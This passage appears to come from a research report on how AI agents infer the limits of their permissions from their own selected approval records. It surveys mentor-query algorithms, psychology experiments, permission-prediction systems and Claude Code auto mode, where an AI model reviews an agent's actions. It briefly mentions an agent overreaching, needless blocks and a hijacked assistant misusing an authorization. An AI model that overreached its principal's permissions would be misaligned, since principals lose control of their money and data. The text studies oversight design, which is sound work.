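Several algorithms act where they have good grounds for confidence and otherwise ask a person, usually called a mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, designed one for settings where a single mistake can be irreparable. It works as follows:

1. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor however familiar the situation is. It then lowers the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently.
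2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, according to the weights, and notes the action that the policy recommends.
3. It looks for the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If the situation is close enough, the agent acts. If not, it asks and stores the answer.

The random questions keep the number of wrong actions low, and the similarity test limits the loss from each one. The main assumption, "local generalization", is that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do in the present one. A constant L again limits the possible loss per unit of distance. Unlike SafeOpt, the agent doesn't need to know L, but without L nobody can calculate how safe the agent is after a given number of steps.

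The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Under these assumptions, the gap between the mentor's and the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run shrinks to zero as the run gets longer, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks. Without a learnable class, no such algorithm exists. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the range of situations into many sections, each with its own independent right answer. An agent that asks too seldom must guess in most of them, and in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

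The guaranteed decline in questions is slow. With two features, such as price and number of recipients, halving the share of purchases that need a question takes roughly 1,000 times as many purchases, if we ignore constants and logarithms. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this to 64 times. But even this lower factor grows exponentially with the number of features, reaching about four million with ten. These are worst-case guarantees, so an agent may do much better in practice.

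The 2025 algorithm must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor would from the same start, in a world where some actions are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Trial and error can't achieve this, because one untried action may lead to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without help.

Local generalization seems to fail in the earlier example of the principal who needs a manager's signature for purchases above 100 dollars. The 2025 paper discusses a similar case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray exceeds 3 millimetres. It argues that a good description would not count 3 and 3.1 millimetres as similar. The purchasing assistant would likewise need a measure of similarity that already takes the signature rule into account.

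The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps the most probable models of the world that together hold, say, 95% of its belief, and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. It defers to a mentor if even the best plan has a worst-case value of zero, or if a randomly drawn guess about the mentor's policy predicts a large enough improvement. In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it defers falls to zero.

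With enough pessimism, the agent also probably never causes a new kind of event unless the mentor chose the action. One possible model matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Since the event has never happened, no observation counts against this model, so the agent keeps it in the set and avoids the event. If the purchasing assistant had no answer about subscriptions, it would therefore have a reason to leave them to the principal.

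The proof requires that the true world is among the models and that actual rewards never fall below some positive amount. The calculation is also intractable in general. In a post introducing the agent, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting, and questioned how useful a very pessimistic agent would be.

A later design, described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), imitates the mentor and asks more often when its leading models of the mentor disagree. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks with the probability left over. Suppose one model predicts that the mentor would buy an item with probability 0.9 and decline with probability 0.1, while another predicts 0.6 and 0.4. The agent buys with probability 0.6, declines with probability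 0.1, and asks with the remaining 0.3.

Cohen and colleagues tested it on a toy problem where an agent picks restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, who quit if the choices stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the agent asked the mentor an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Only about three steps in eight required choosing a restaurant, so the agent asked about roughly 4% of its choices. The agent's half a million models included the mentor's true policy, which no developer could guarantee for a real principal.

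The cubes of this agent's chances of asking provably add up to a finite number over infinite time. At about the slowest decline this allows, the chance is 10% after 1,000 steps and 1% after a million. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) calls the result encouraging but names the continuing need for human oversight as a possible drawback. According to the same paper, pessimism makes an imitator avoid anything the mentor might never do, rather than only what it knows the mentor would never do.

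These designs partly escape the selection problem, because the agent presents a situation and the mentor decides what to do, which may be something the agent would never have proposed. But the mentor's choices don't show where the permitted set ends. A principal who always buys the cheapest paper may be happy for the agent to buy a better one, but an agent that copies the principal's purchases would keep asking about it.

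### What probing costs

Each question takes up the principal's attention, and a principal who is asked too many will answer carelessly. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Hoque and others on grouping questions, since people often find several in a row less disruptive than the same number spread over a day. Hoque's system starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate falls below a lower one. It asks more questions in total but interrupts less often.

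Halving also requires questions about purchases that nobody needs. A household that buys printer paper gains little from its assistant learning whether the assistant may spend 525 dollars. Even if larger purchases do come up, waiting for them can take fewer questions. As calculated earlier, asking only about record-high prices takes about five questions for the next 100 permitted purchases in random order, compared with seven for halving. Probing makes more sense when prices keep rising, or when the principal is about to be out of reach.

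The principal may also answer less reliably when asked about an imaginary purchase. They can judge whether a 525-dollar office chair is worth buying, but if asked only about spending 525 dollars, they can't tell whether the money is for a chair or a case of champagne. If the principal says yes, the assistant has an authorization that no task required, which it or someone who hijacks it could later misuse.

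If the principal can put a limit into words, the assistant can ask, "How much may I spend without checking with you?" One reply can replace all seven halving questions. But it settles only the feature the assistant thought to ask about, so a reply of 60 dollars leaves the 30-dollar monthly subscription as uncertain as before.

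## Experiments on how people generalize from selected examples

In the earlier calculations, the same four approvals can support a 100-dollar purchase or count heavily against it, depending on how the assistant chose its proposals. Psychologists have tested whether people also take selection into account when they generalize. They show everyone the same examples, tell each group something different about how the examples were chosen, and compare how far each group generalizes.

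### One sample of birds, two explanations

Hayes and colleagues adapted their imaginary island from two experiments published in 2009, with a total of 126 adults. In the first, 72 people saw 20 robins with "plaxium" blood. One group read that the robins happened to be in the laboratory (category sampling), and another that researchers had picked animals known to have plaxium (property sampling). Everyone then estimated, for each of several kinds of animal, including pigeons, owls and ostriches, how many out of ten would have it. In the category group, 11 of 18 people gave at least two of the three other kinds of bird as high an estimate as robins, but only three people in the property group did.

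A third group of 18 people read nothing about how the sample was selected, as is usually the case for an agent reading its own log. Only one of them generalized that freely, and the group's estimates fell as the animals became less like robins. People given no explanation therefore did not assume that the sample was uninformative about other birds.

The second experiment made the selection more vivid. Its 54 participants opened 20 of 50 files, which carried labels such as "Songbird" or "Plaxium" depending on the group. The same pattern appeared: 11 of 18 people in the category group generalized freely, compared with five in the property group.

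The first experiment by Hayes and colleagues added negative examples. They divided 100 students into four equal groups, and each student clicked on boxes that revealed 20 small birds, all with plaxium. Half the students received the category-sampling explanation (a shortage of time), and half received the property-sampling explanation (a screening test for plaxium). Half of the students given each explanation then also saw five animals without plaxium (a crow, a seagull, an eagle, a squirrel and a frog). Finally, all the students estimated how many of ten sparrows, pigeons, owls, ostriches, mice and lizards would have plaxium.

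Students generalized more narrowly when they believed the birds had passed a screening test. The Bayes factor, which measures the strength of the evidence for a difference rather than its size, was about 14, meaning the results were 14 times as probable if the explanation mattered as if it didn't. The five negative examples sharply lowered the estimates in the category group, with a Bayes factor above 10,000. In the property group, the Bayes factor was only 1.4, so there was no clear evidence of a change. This fits the theory, because the absence of larger birds had already given that group implicit negative evidence.

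A few refusals of more expensive purchases would likewise teach a lot to an assistant that has proposed only cheap ones.

In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) told 184 adults that three living things, such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels, shared a property, and asked how likely it was that all mammals had it. Some participants read that the examples were chosen to illustrate the variety of things with the property. Others read that a student had found the examples by opening a book at random pages. The average rating was 4.33 out of 7 in the first group and 5.23 in the second.

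The explanation mattered less when the examples were varied, such as dogs, rats and whales. Three similar animals suggest a narrow category if people believe someone chose them to be helpful, but three very different animals fit only a broad category, however they were chosen. Likewise, an assistant with approvals for a chair, a train ticket and a box of ink would have less need to know its proposal policy than one with fifty approvals for ink.

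### Sample size and rare cases

In their second experiment, Hayes and colleagues asked 225 people to imagine using a robot to look for plaxium in rocks on another planet. In one version, the robot's claw could hold only small rocks. In the other, a camera picked out rocks that contained plaxium. All the rocks in the sample were small. After two rocks, the groups' judgments about large rocks did not clearly differ. After six, the camera group was more doubtful than the claw group that large rocks contained plaxium, and the difference was larger after 12. The size principle predicts this pattern.

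But sample size may change the explanation's effect only when people watch the sample grow. In another version of the bird task, 465 participants each saw only one sample size. The explanation still affected their judgments, but its effect did not vary with sample size.

The third experiment, with 789 people, varied how common large rocks were. Because the absence of a rare kind is weak evidence, the two explanations should lead to more similar judgments when large rocks are rare. Hayes and colleagues found no clear sign of this when one kind of rock was about six times as common as the other. In a fourth experiment, with 423 people, they raised the ratio to about 25 to 1 and showed it as two side-by-side columns of rocks. When large rocks were rare, judgments about the largest rocks no longer differed between the two explanations.

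The same correction matters for an assistant that rarely proposes expensive purchases and whose log omits refusals. People reliably made this kind of correction only when the imbalance was obvious in the display.

The screening test also removes small birds without plaxium, so 20 small birds that test positive don't show that all small birds have it. The statistical model that Hayes and colleagues fitted to the data allowed for this possibility, but participants seemed to give it less weight. Someone reading a log that keeps only approvals could make the same mistake, concluding that the principal always approves ink when the log leaves out any refusals.

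The explanation itself had an effect in all nine experiments that Hayes and colleagues ran. However, participants in the rock experiments had to pass a short quiz about the selection before continuing. The results show that people can use an explanation they have received and understood, but they are much weaker evidence that people would ask for one, or that an agent would consider its own proposal policy without a prompt.

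### When people have to work out the selection themselves

In their first experiment, Navarro and colleagues gave 22 students examples, such as temperatures at which a bacterium had survived, and asked how likely it was to survive at others. The students then received more examples, which often left one or both ends of the range unchanged. When an end stayed the same, only a learner who gives some weight to strong sampling should become more doubtful about temperatures beyond it. On average, the students' estimates beyond an unchanged end fell by only 2.3 percentage points.

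Individuals varied widely around this average. Each student made 216 judgments, enough for Navarro and colleagues to estimate θ, the weight on strong sampling, for each person and scenario. In the bacterium scenario, one student's answers fitted a θ of 0.02 and another's fitted 0.47. For the four approved purchases and the uniform prior, the first value gives an 89% chance that the limit is at least 100 dollars, and the second gives 17%. Two people could therefore read the same record and disagree about whether the assistant should ask.

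In a second experiment, 20 people imagined exploring the tropics. Some read that they had gathered fruit more or less at random, and others read that a local guide had given them delicious fruit. A helpful guide presumably wouldn't offer bad fruit, so the second story implies strong sampling. Estimates of θ did not detectably differ between the two groups (p = 0.95).

Navarro and colleagues suggest that the hint may have been too subtle, and the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The experiment with rabbits and raccoons combined explicit instructions with extra questions that made the selection look either helpful or random, which had worked better than a story alone. A developer who wants an agent to allow for missing refusals should therefore probably state in the log that refusals are missing, instead of relying on the agent to infer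 this from the format.

### Negative examples from a helpful source

A negative example can also make people generalize more widely. People who know that Mozart's music produces alpha waves in the brain are more willing to believe that Bach's does too after hearing that Metallica's does not. The contrast suggests that the property belongs to classical music in general.

*How do people learn from negative evidence?* (Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues, 2015) reports this pattern in three experiments. In the third, the pattern remained when people believed a helpful person had chosen the facts, but disappeared when they believed the facts had been chosen at random.

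The same distinction applies to refusals. If the principal volunteers "no subscriptions", the assistant has some reason to think that ordinary one-off purchases are acceptable, because the principal chose that example to mark a boundary. If the assistant proposes a subscription and the principal refuses it, the refusal supports that conclusion much less, because the assistant chose the example.

### What people infer about acts that no rule mentions

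Many permission systems store rules, and a reader of those rules must decide whether acts that no rule covers are allowed. Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, call the assumptions that fill such gaps closure principles. A principle of liberty allows anything not forbidden, while residual prohibition forbids anything not permitted. In several experiments, people who learned prohibitions inferred the principle of liberty, and people who learned permissions inferred residual prohibition.

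In *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with 80 adults. Participants read about mice on a farm with four barns and a rule book containing only two rules, which allowed mice to visit the red and yellow barns for half of the participants and forbade both visits for the rest. Participants then rated whether a mouse may visit the green barn, on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible). The average rating was 1.93 after the permissions and 5.74 after the prohibitions, although neither rule book mentioned the green barn.

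Nichols and Gaus based their predictions on the idea that learners expect a teacher to know the rules and choose informative examples. A teacher who lists two permitted barns would presumably have listed a third if it were permitted. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) reports an earlier series of studies in which some participants gave this kind of reason, saying that a ban on the green barn would have been in the rules.

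People generalize less consistently from permissions than from prohibitions. In two of those earlier studies, with 114 and 49 participants, people who learned prohibitions reliably treated the unmentioned act as allowed, but the answers of those who learned permissions did not differ from chance. Nichols and Gaus also found that people who learned one rule of each kind tended to treat an unmentioned act as allowed, though less so when the act could cause harm.

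Instructions to an agent are often obligations, such as "order more ink". Stegall and colleagues told another 40 adults that mice must visit the red and yellow barns. When asked whether a visit to the green barn was permissible, participants gave an average rating of 4.02, not reliably different from the midpoint of 3.5, although they tended to deny that the visit was forbidden. A list of required tasks thus gave people a much less definite idea of what else was allowed than a list of prohibitions did.

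*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, reports that children who learned prohibitions were reluctant to allow unmentioned acts until age five.

A file of saved approvals contains only acts the agent proposed, although it looks like a list of permissions. An agent that applied residual prohibition to the file would repeat the error of counting unproposed acts as refused. If a file contains only refusals, a reader who assumes that everything else is allowed may make the opposite mistake and overreach, unless the principal wrote the list to be complete.

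### Learning outcomes only after saying yes

Lenders and apple tasters learn how an option turns out only if they accept it. *Constructivist Coding* (Elwin, Juslin and colleagues, 2007) tested how people learn from this selective feedback. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an investor who sees a company's results only after investing in it.

The selective feedback did not make people's decisions worse, despite a common concern that it would. Participants used their general knowledge of the task to infer the outcomes they hadn't observed, so they learned from a rejected option as if they had seen its probable result. This is more hopeful than the hot stove effect would suggest, but it doesn't show that the inferred outcomes are always right. Someone who wrongly rejects a good company and remembers it as a probable loss becomes more confident because of a loss that never happened.

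The purchasing assistant would make this mistake if it dropped the 80-dollar lamp and recorded that the principal would have refused it. In a later session, the assistant could mistake its guess for the principal's answer. To avoid this, it can record the lamp as considered and dropped, and leave the principal's answer blank.

### Language models

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) examines whether language models are sensitive to suspicious coincidences when they generalize from examples. A suspicious coincidence occurs when all the examples fall within a narrow category even though a broader one would also fit, such as four purchases that all cost 50 dollars or less when the limit might be 1,000. Under the size principle, the coincidence is evidence for the narrow category.

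However, an agent that reads its own approvals needs more than sensitivity to coincidences. A model that always favours the narrow category would do so even when the approved examples are cheap only because it never proposed anything expensive. A researcher could test for this by giving a model the same approvals with different explanations of how the proposals were chosen, then checking whether its inferred boundary moves in the right direction. One version should include no explanation, because an agent usually sees its own record without one.

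## Tests of systems that learn permissions from recorded decisions

A system that learns permissions can score well just because its test resembles its training record. If the principal would approve nearly every act in the test, a program that allows everything will also score well. A test's usefulness therefore depends on who chose the cases and whether the cases include acts the principal would refuse.

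### Similarity as the source of reach

Ou's policy gateway, from May 2026, estimates the probability that a human supervisor would approve each proposed action. It assumes that the supervisor has an unobserved risk tolerance, a number f(x) for every combination x of an action and its context. A formula called a probit link turns this number into a probability:

P(approve | x) = Φ(f(x))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A tolerance of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, 1 gives 84%, and 2 gives 98%. One careless approval would break the closure algorithm, but it only shifts this model's estimate because the model treats answers as probabilistic.

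The gateway can't observe f, so it starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. A second formula, the kernel, sets how strongly the tolerance for one action is correlated with the tolerance for another. Ou multiplies three similarities, for the action a, the context c and the time t:

k(x, x′) = k_tool(a, a′) × k_context(c, c′) × k_time(t, t′)

An approval therefore has little effect on the estimate for a new case that differs greatly in any of the three factors. If the supervisor lets the agent write a file to a project's source folder, the gateway also raises its estimate for the test folder. If the supervisor denies a database command that deletes a table, the gateway also lowers its estimate for a command that empties one. The time factor gives old answers less weight because a supervisor's tolerance can change.

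After each answer, the gateway updates its estimate of f. For a new action, the estimate has a mean μ and a variance σ², and the probability of approval is approximately

p = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

Suppose the gateway runs an action when p is above 90%, blocks it when p is below 10%, and otherwise asks. If μ is 2 and the variance is 0.1, p is 97% and the action runs. With the same μ and a variance of 4, p is 81% and the gateway asks. A larger variance moves p closer to 50%, so this gateway is less likely to ignore uncertainty than a system that uses only its best guess. Ou also sets the starting estimate so that the gateway asks about an entirely new tool.

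For the purchasing assistant, the four approvals would raise the estimate considerably for a 45-dollar purchase, less for an 80-dollar one, and hardly at all for a 300-dollar one. The kernel determines how quickly the effect fades as the price rises above the approved amounts. Approvals at or below 50 dollars can't show whether the principal regards 80 dollars as similar to 50.

### The simulation

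Ou tested the gateway in six runs of 1,500 decisions each, using a simulated supervisor. The actions combined 18 tools, eight levels of sensitivity for the file or other resource involved, and seven kinds of task. The supervisor's trust grew until decision 750, when it abruptly reset. While trust was low, the supervisor also vetoed actions that were both irreversible and sensitive. The gateway had to infer the veto and the changes in trust from the supervisor's answers.

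Ou used the first 560 decisions for learning and the next 490 for setting the thresholds. In this second phase, the gateway decided 68% of the actions by itself, with 97.3% accuracy and a false-allow rate of 2.4%. These figures could be slightly optimistic because Ou tuned the thresholds on the same decisions. But on the final 450 decisions, with the thresholds fixed, the gateway decided 64% by itself and its accuracy rose to 99.7%. Over the last two phases, it asked 508 questions on average, compared with 940 for a system that always asks.

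A simpler program that learned about each tool separately decided every action in the second phase and was right only 69% of the time. Its false-allow rate was 2.7%, about the same as the gateway's, so most of its errors must have been blocks on actions that the supervisor would have approved. In this simulation, the kernel mainly prevented needless refusals and made little difference to the false-allow rate.

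The test most relevant to the scope of an agent's permissions was writing a file to a test directory, a combination the gateway had never asked about. The gateway made the correct decision 98.7% of the time, and the simpler program 66.7%. The simpler program's standard deviation was 47.1 percentage points, which is what four runs that were always right and two that were always wrong would produce, so it was effectively guessing once per run.

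This is good evidence that a kernel can extend permission correctly when it measures the right similarities. Ou gave the kernel each tool's risk attributes, such as whether its effects are reversible, and the simulated supervisor judged actions by their risk. A real principal may care about something the kernel leaves out, such as whether a purchase renews. The test also covered only one combination that the gateway had not asked about, and that combination closely resembled others it had asked about.

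The simulation also supplied the actions. It had no agent that avoided proposals likely to fail, and its supervisor both approved and denied actions. The 98.7% result therefore doesn't show how the gateway would perform with a record of the proposals an agent tends to choose.

### Where the gateway stops asking

The gateway creates its own selection problem because it asks only when its estimate falls between the two thresholds. Ou compared this rule with asking the same number of questions at random. The gateway's rule decided 76.5% of cases correctly, compared with 78.4% for random asking.

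The difference is small and varied between runs, but in a further comparison random asking scored higher both with the reset in trust (76.2% to 75.8%) and without it (83.9% to 80.6%), so the supervisor's change of mind can't explain the result. Ou attributes it to a known weakness of asking only about uncertain cases when one answer is much more common than the other. The gateway never rechecks the regions where its confidence is high, and the time factor doesn't itself trigger new questions.

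The assistant found a spending limit in seven questions by halving because it could safely assume there was exactly one limit. The gateway can't assume this, and its own estimate determines which errors it can discover. Ou suggests a rule that also accounts for how recently the gateway has checked a region. The occasional random questions suggested earlier would be a simpler remedy.

### Answers to questions that researchers chose

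Wu and colleagues recruited 205 people and tested prediction on the answers of 181 of them. A language model drafted requests that someone might make of an assistant, in eight areas of life from entertainment to finance, and the researchers reviewed the drafts. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether to share data for such requests. Five questions included data that the task didn't need. Participants could choose to always share, share but ask next time, refuse but ask next time, or never share.

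The prediction system gave a language model the person's earlier answers, along with recommendations based on people who had answered similarly. It was right 85.1% of the time. With no earlier answers from the person, its accuracy was 66.9%, and answers from one to four earlier requests raised that by 10.8 percentage points.

The data contained 5,244 permissions and 2,319 refusals, so a program that always shared would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than the system without history. The full system was much better than that program because it wrongly shared data in only 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused, though that is still about one in seven.

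Wu and colleagues also report 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of the requests. A user who wanted that accuracy would still have to decide roughly three-quarters of the requests themselves.

Even the 85.1% figure leaves out many of the hardest cases. The researchers trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers, and excluded people who gave those answers for fewer than five requests. On average, participants chose "always" 33.8% of the time and "never" 10.7%, so more than half of the answers were of the "ask me next time" kind. People probably gave these answers most often when they were unsure or when the circumstances mattered. The researchers dropped these answers after collecting them, whereas an agent that proposes only safe acts loses borderline cases because it never asks about them.

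The test also provides little evidence of how well the system predicts permissions in an unfamiliar area. The test questions were kept out of the training data, but a person's history could include other questions from the same area of life. One participant was generally willing to share data about travel, health and the smart home but not about finance, shopping or social life. The system was right about this person only 49.0% of the time. Wu and colleagues suspect that it applied the willingness from the first group of areas to the second, and the reluctance from the second to the first. An agent with approvals only from travel tasks would risk the same error with anyone whose preferences differ in this way.

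A system can predict people's answers correctly without identifying the permitted set. When participants mistakenly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system trained on such answers could learn to repeat the mistake.

### Requests sampled from everyday phone use

Smartphone makers faced a similar problem years before AI agents. Since version 6, Android has asked the user the first time an app wants a certain kind of data, then applied the answer to all later requests of that kind from that app. To measure how well this works, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues modified the phones of 131 people in early 2016 to ask about once a day whether the user would have allowed a request that an app had just made (*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*).

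The participants answered 4,224 prompts and wanted to deny 60% of them. This is a much higher share of refusals than an agent's record usually contains, partly because the apps didn't choose their requests to match what the user would approve. The researchers also told participants that their answers wouldn't affect the apps, and they acknowledge that people might deny fewer requests if an app stopped working as a result.

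Asking once and reusing the answer had a median error rate of 15.4%, but it was wrong about 36% of the time for the 47% of participants whose answers depended on whether the app was visible. For example, someone might share their location with a map app while using it to navigate, but not while it runs unseen in the background. Permission in the first case doesn't extend to the second, although the app and the data are the same.

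A model that used the app's visibility, the app on the screen and the person's earlier answers reduced the error rate to 7.8%. Unwanted disclosures fell from 10.01% of decisions to 4.2%. Another version learned first from other users and then from this user's first answer about each new combination of app, data and visibility. After 12 such prompts, its error rate was 3.2%.

Wijesekera and colleagues attribute part of this improvement to asking once about each new combination, which covers more kinds of request than asking repeatedly about common ones. In Ou's result, by contrast, asking about uncertain cases gave no advantage. The two methods differ because a new combination prompts a question even if the model is already confident about it.

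The way the prompts were sampled limits what the error rates can show. The software was more likely to ask about frequent combinations, and it asked about each at most three times. As a result, 55.3% of the prompts concerned the names of nearby wireless networks, and only 0.54%, about 23 prompts, concerned browsing history. A model could be wrong about every request for browsing history with almost no effect on its overall error rate.

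The researchers chose this sampling because frequent requests cause the most interruptions, but for an agent, a rare act may matter most. A deliberate sampling rule still has an advantage over an agent's unwritten habits. If the software records each case's chance of selection, an analyst can use weighting to correct for uneven sampling, at least among requests that had some chance of triggering a prompt. A developer could copy this design by having the agent ask, after a random sample of its automatic actions, whether the principal would have allowed them. The sample would also need to include some acts that the agent considered and dropped.

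### Logs in which people chose their own requests

Organizations keep logs of who asked to open which file or door, and whether the system let them. Some programs search these logs for general rules, such as "all engineers may use this database". The logs resemble the agent's record of its own proposals, because employees mostly request what they expect to get. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, studied logs from Amazon and the Swiss university ETH Zurich. Each log contained less than 10% of all possible requests, and the system had authorized more than 95% of the logged requests.

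An example in the thesis shows how a rule can reach too far. In an imaginary organization of 48 people, three quarters of the French staff have requested and received a certain permission, but no French technician has ever asked for it. Two thirds of the engineers have received it, including all the French ones and half of the American ones. A common measure, called confidence, scores each rule as follows:

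Conf(r) = authorized requests that r covers / all possible requests that r covers

The rule "all French staff" scores 0.75 and "all engineers" scores 0.67, so a program that relies on confidence chooses the first. It would give the permission to every French technician without evidence from a technician.

Cotrini Jimenez proposes a measure called reliability, which is the lowest confidence in any sufficiently large subgroup:

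Rel(r) = min Conf(r and r′), over every subgroup r′ with at least T possible requests

With T set to 4, the rule "all French staff" scores 0 because of the technicians, and "all engineers" scores 0.5, the figure for the American engineers. The first rule is overly permissive by the thesis's definition because it covers a group with little or no support. The Rhapsody algorithm keeps only rules that cover no denied request and have a reliability above a chosen minimum.

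This measure penalizes a rule for authorizing requests that nobody has made. It treats unmade requests as refused, which was a mistake when the aim was to estimate what the principal permits. Cotrini Jimenez defends doing so here because employees soon complain if the system wrongly denies them something, whereas a wrong authorization can go unnoticed. And if a group has never requested a permission, its members probably seldom need it.

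The defence works for an agent that has never proposed subscriptions because no task called for one, but less well for an agent that stopped proposing them after two early refusals. The measure also does not distinguish rare proposals from rare permission. In the office example, counting each opportunity as a possible request gives a confidence of only 0.4% for equipment, although the weighted estimate was that the principal would permit about 40%.

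The thesis also explains why cross-validation, the usual test, misses overly permissive rules. It hides part of the log during training and checks the rules against the hidden part. Because no French technician appears anywhere in the log, the rule "all French staff" can pass with a perfect score.

Universal cross-validation, which Cotrini Jimenez proposes instead, adds the requests that are missing from the log. It calculates a policy's precision as

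precision = hidden authorized requests that it allows / all requests outside the training data that it allows

Suppose the test hides 10 authorized requests. Policy A allows 9 of them and 11 requests that nobody made, while policy B allows 8 of them and 2 that nobody made. On the ordinary test, which measures the share of hidden requests allowed, A scores 90% and B scores 80%. But A's precision is 9/20, or 45%, and B's is 8/10, or 80%. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, is 0.60 for A and 0.80 for B.

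In 80% of the comparisons on the logs, the policies selected by universal cross-validation had F1 scores at least as high as those selected by ordinary cross-validation, and the improvement was usually at least 30%. However, this version of the F1 score counts every request that a policy allows but nobody made as an error, so the comparison is partly circular. On a real log, nobody knows which of those requests the organization would have wanted to allow. Cotrini Jimenez reports false positive rates near zero for Rhapsody, but that rate counts only denied requests in the log, which are rare and mostly due to human error. The labels also come from the existing access system, so the new rules may copy its mistakes.

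### Rules that users write in advance

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents tend to offer automatic AI checks as the only alternative to constant permission requests, and users can't always control those checks. A principal could instead write standing rules. A rule such as "never spend money" covers purchases the agent has never proposed, so it doesn't depend on which actions the agent chose to propose.

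In Yan's August 2026 study, 35 people wrote such rules for four kinds of act: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "allow" for 10 of the 140 rules and "never" for 16. The other 114 were "ask", which leaves the decision until the act comes up.

The people who wrote rules blocked fewer of the seven extra actions than the 34 people who were asked about every action (adjusted difference 20.1 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points fewer than a third group of 44, for whom a model allowed some actions automatically and referred the rest, but this difference wasn't reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Of the 148 extra actions that went ahead in the rule-writing group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the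 agent asked.

Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing them. The broad categories may partly explain why participants were reluctant to decide in advance. A single spending rule had to cover both the airport ride the user had requested and travel insurance that nobody had requested. But broad categories can't be the whole explanation, because 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information even though no assigned task required it. When they wrote the rule, they couldn't know which requests would come.

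Yan suggests combining the two approaches. After several approved messages to the same recipient, the agent could propose a standing rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. The suggestion would start from the agent's selected record, but the principal would see the scope of the rule before accepting it. (The next section covers a deployed tool that builds allow rules from transcripts.)

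### Which tests could detect the bias

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a program that allows everything. The higher this figure, the less the test penalizes overreach.

| Test | Who chose the cases | Refusals | Accuracy of allowing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ou | The simulation | Included | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | The researchers | "Never" included, "ask me next time" dropped | 69% |
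| Wijesekera and colleagues | Software, sampling the apps' requests | Included, 60% of answers | 40% |
| Cotrini Jimenez, real logs | The people making the requests | Included, under 5% of the log | Over 95% |
| Yan, asking every time | The researcher | Included | 73% |

A test can detect the bias only if it includes the principal's answers about acts that an agent would have left out of its record. Real access logs don't contain those answers, so ordinary cross-validation on a log would miss the bias. Universal cross-validation makes a policy miner more cautious about unrecorded acts, but it can't establish whether that caution is right.

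The other four designs have suitable answers, because no agent filtered the cases. But none of these studies trained a system on a filtered record and then tested it on the acts the filter had removed. Their accuracy figures therefore measure learning from a fairly broad set of questions, and an agent that learns from its own proposals will probably do worse.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on the participants' answers that Wu and colleagues have released. They could hide every request that the system without history rated likely to fail, train on the rest, and measure the error rate on the hidden requests. Hiding all of a person's answers about finance would test how well the system predicts answers in a new area. A smaller version could use Yan's participants who answered every question. A system would learn only from their answers about the 11 required actions and then predict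 their answers about the seven extras.

Ou's simulation could also show how the bias develops over time. The simulated agent could stop proposing a kind of action after two denials, or favour actions the supervisor has already approved. Scoring could still use the simulated supervisor's answer to every action, including those the agent no longer proposed.

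## What the records of deployed coding agents show

In daily use, a coding agent chooses its own proposals, which does not happen in the simulations and questionnaires used in most tests of permission prediction. Its users also have a stake in their answers to its proposals, because the commands run on their own files. Anthropic publishes figures on those answers for Claude Code, its own product, and uses them to argue for auto mode, in which an AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

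### Approval rates for commands and for plans

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. Acceptance may have risen because Claude became better at proposing commands that people want, or because people became less careful. The mix of users may also have changed, since anyone who switched to auto mode or turned the prompts off stopped contributing answers.

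Claude Code can also draw up a plan and ask the user to approve it before work starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for single commands. As in Yan's study, the approval rate depends on the mix of proposals. At these rates, if an agent proposed 95 commands and five plans, users would approve about 95 of the 100. If it proposed 50 of each, they would approve about 79, even though their wishes were the same.

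The gap may exist because a plan contains more for a user to dislike, or because users read plans more closely. Anthropic suspects that many people approve commands by reflex, but accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands that a careful user would also approve. The 97% alone isn't enough to tell a careful user with a sensible agent from a user who clicks yes to everything.

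An answer that is "yes" 97% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information by the earlier formula, while an answer to a plan carries up to 0.96 bits, five times as much. But the answer to a plan is harder to interpret, because a user may reject a plan that is too elaborate or starts in the wrong place and still permit every step in it. The 39% rejection rate is therefore not an estimate of the share of acts outside the permitted set.

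### How much one approval proves

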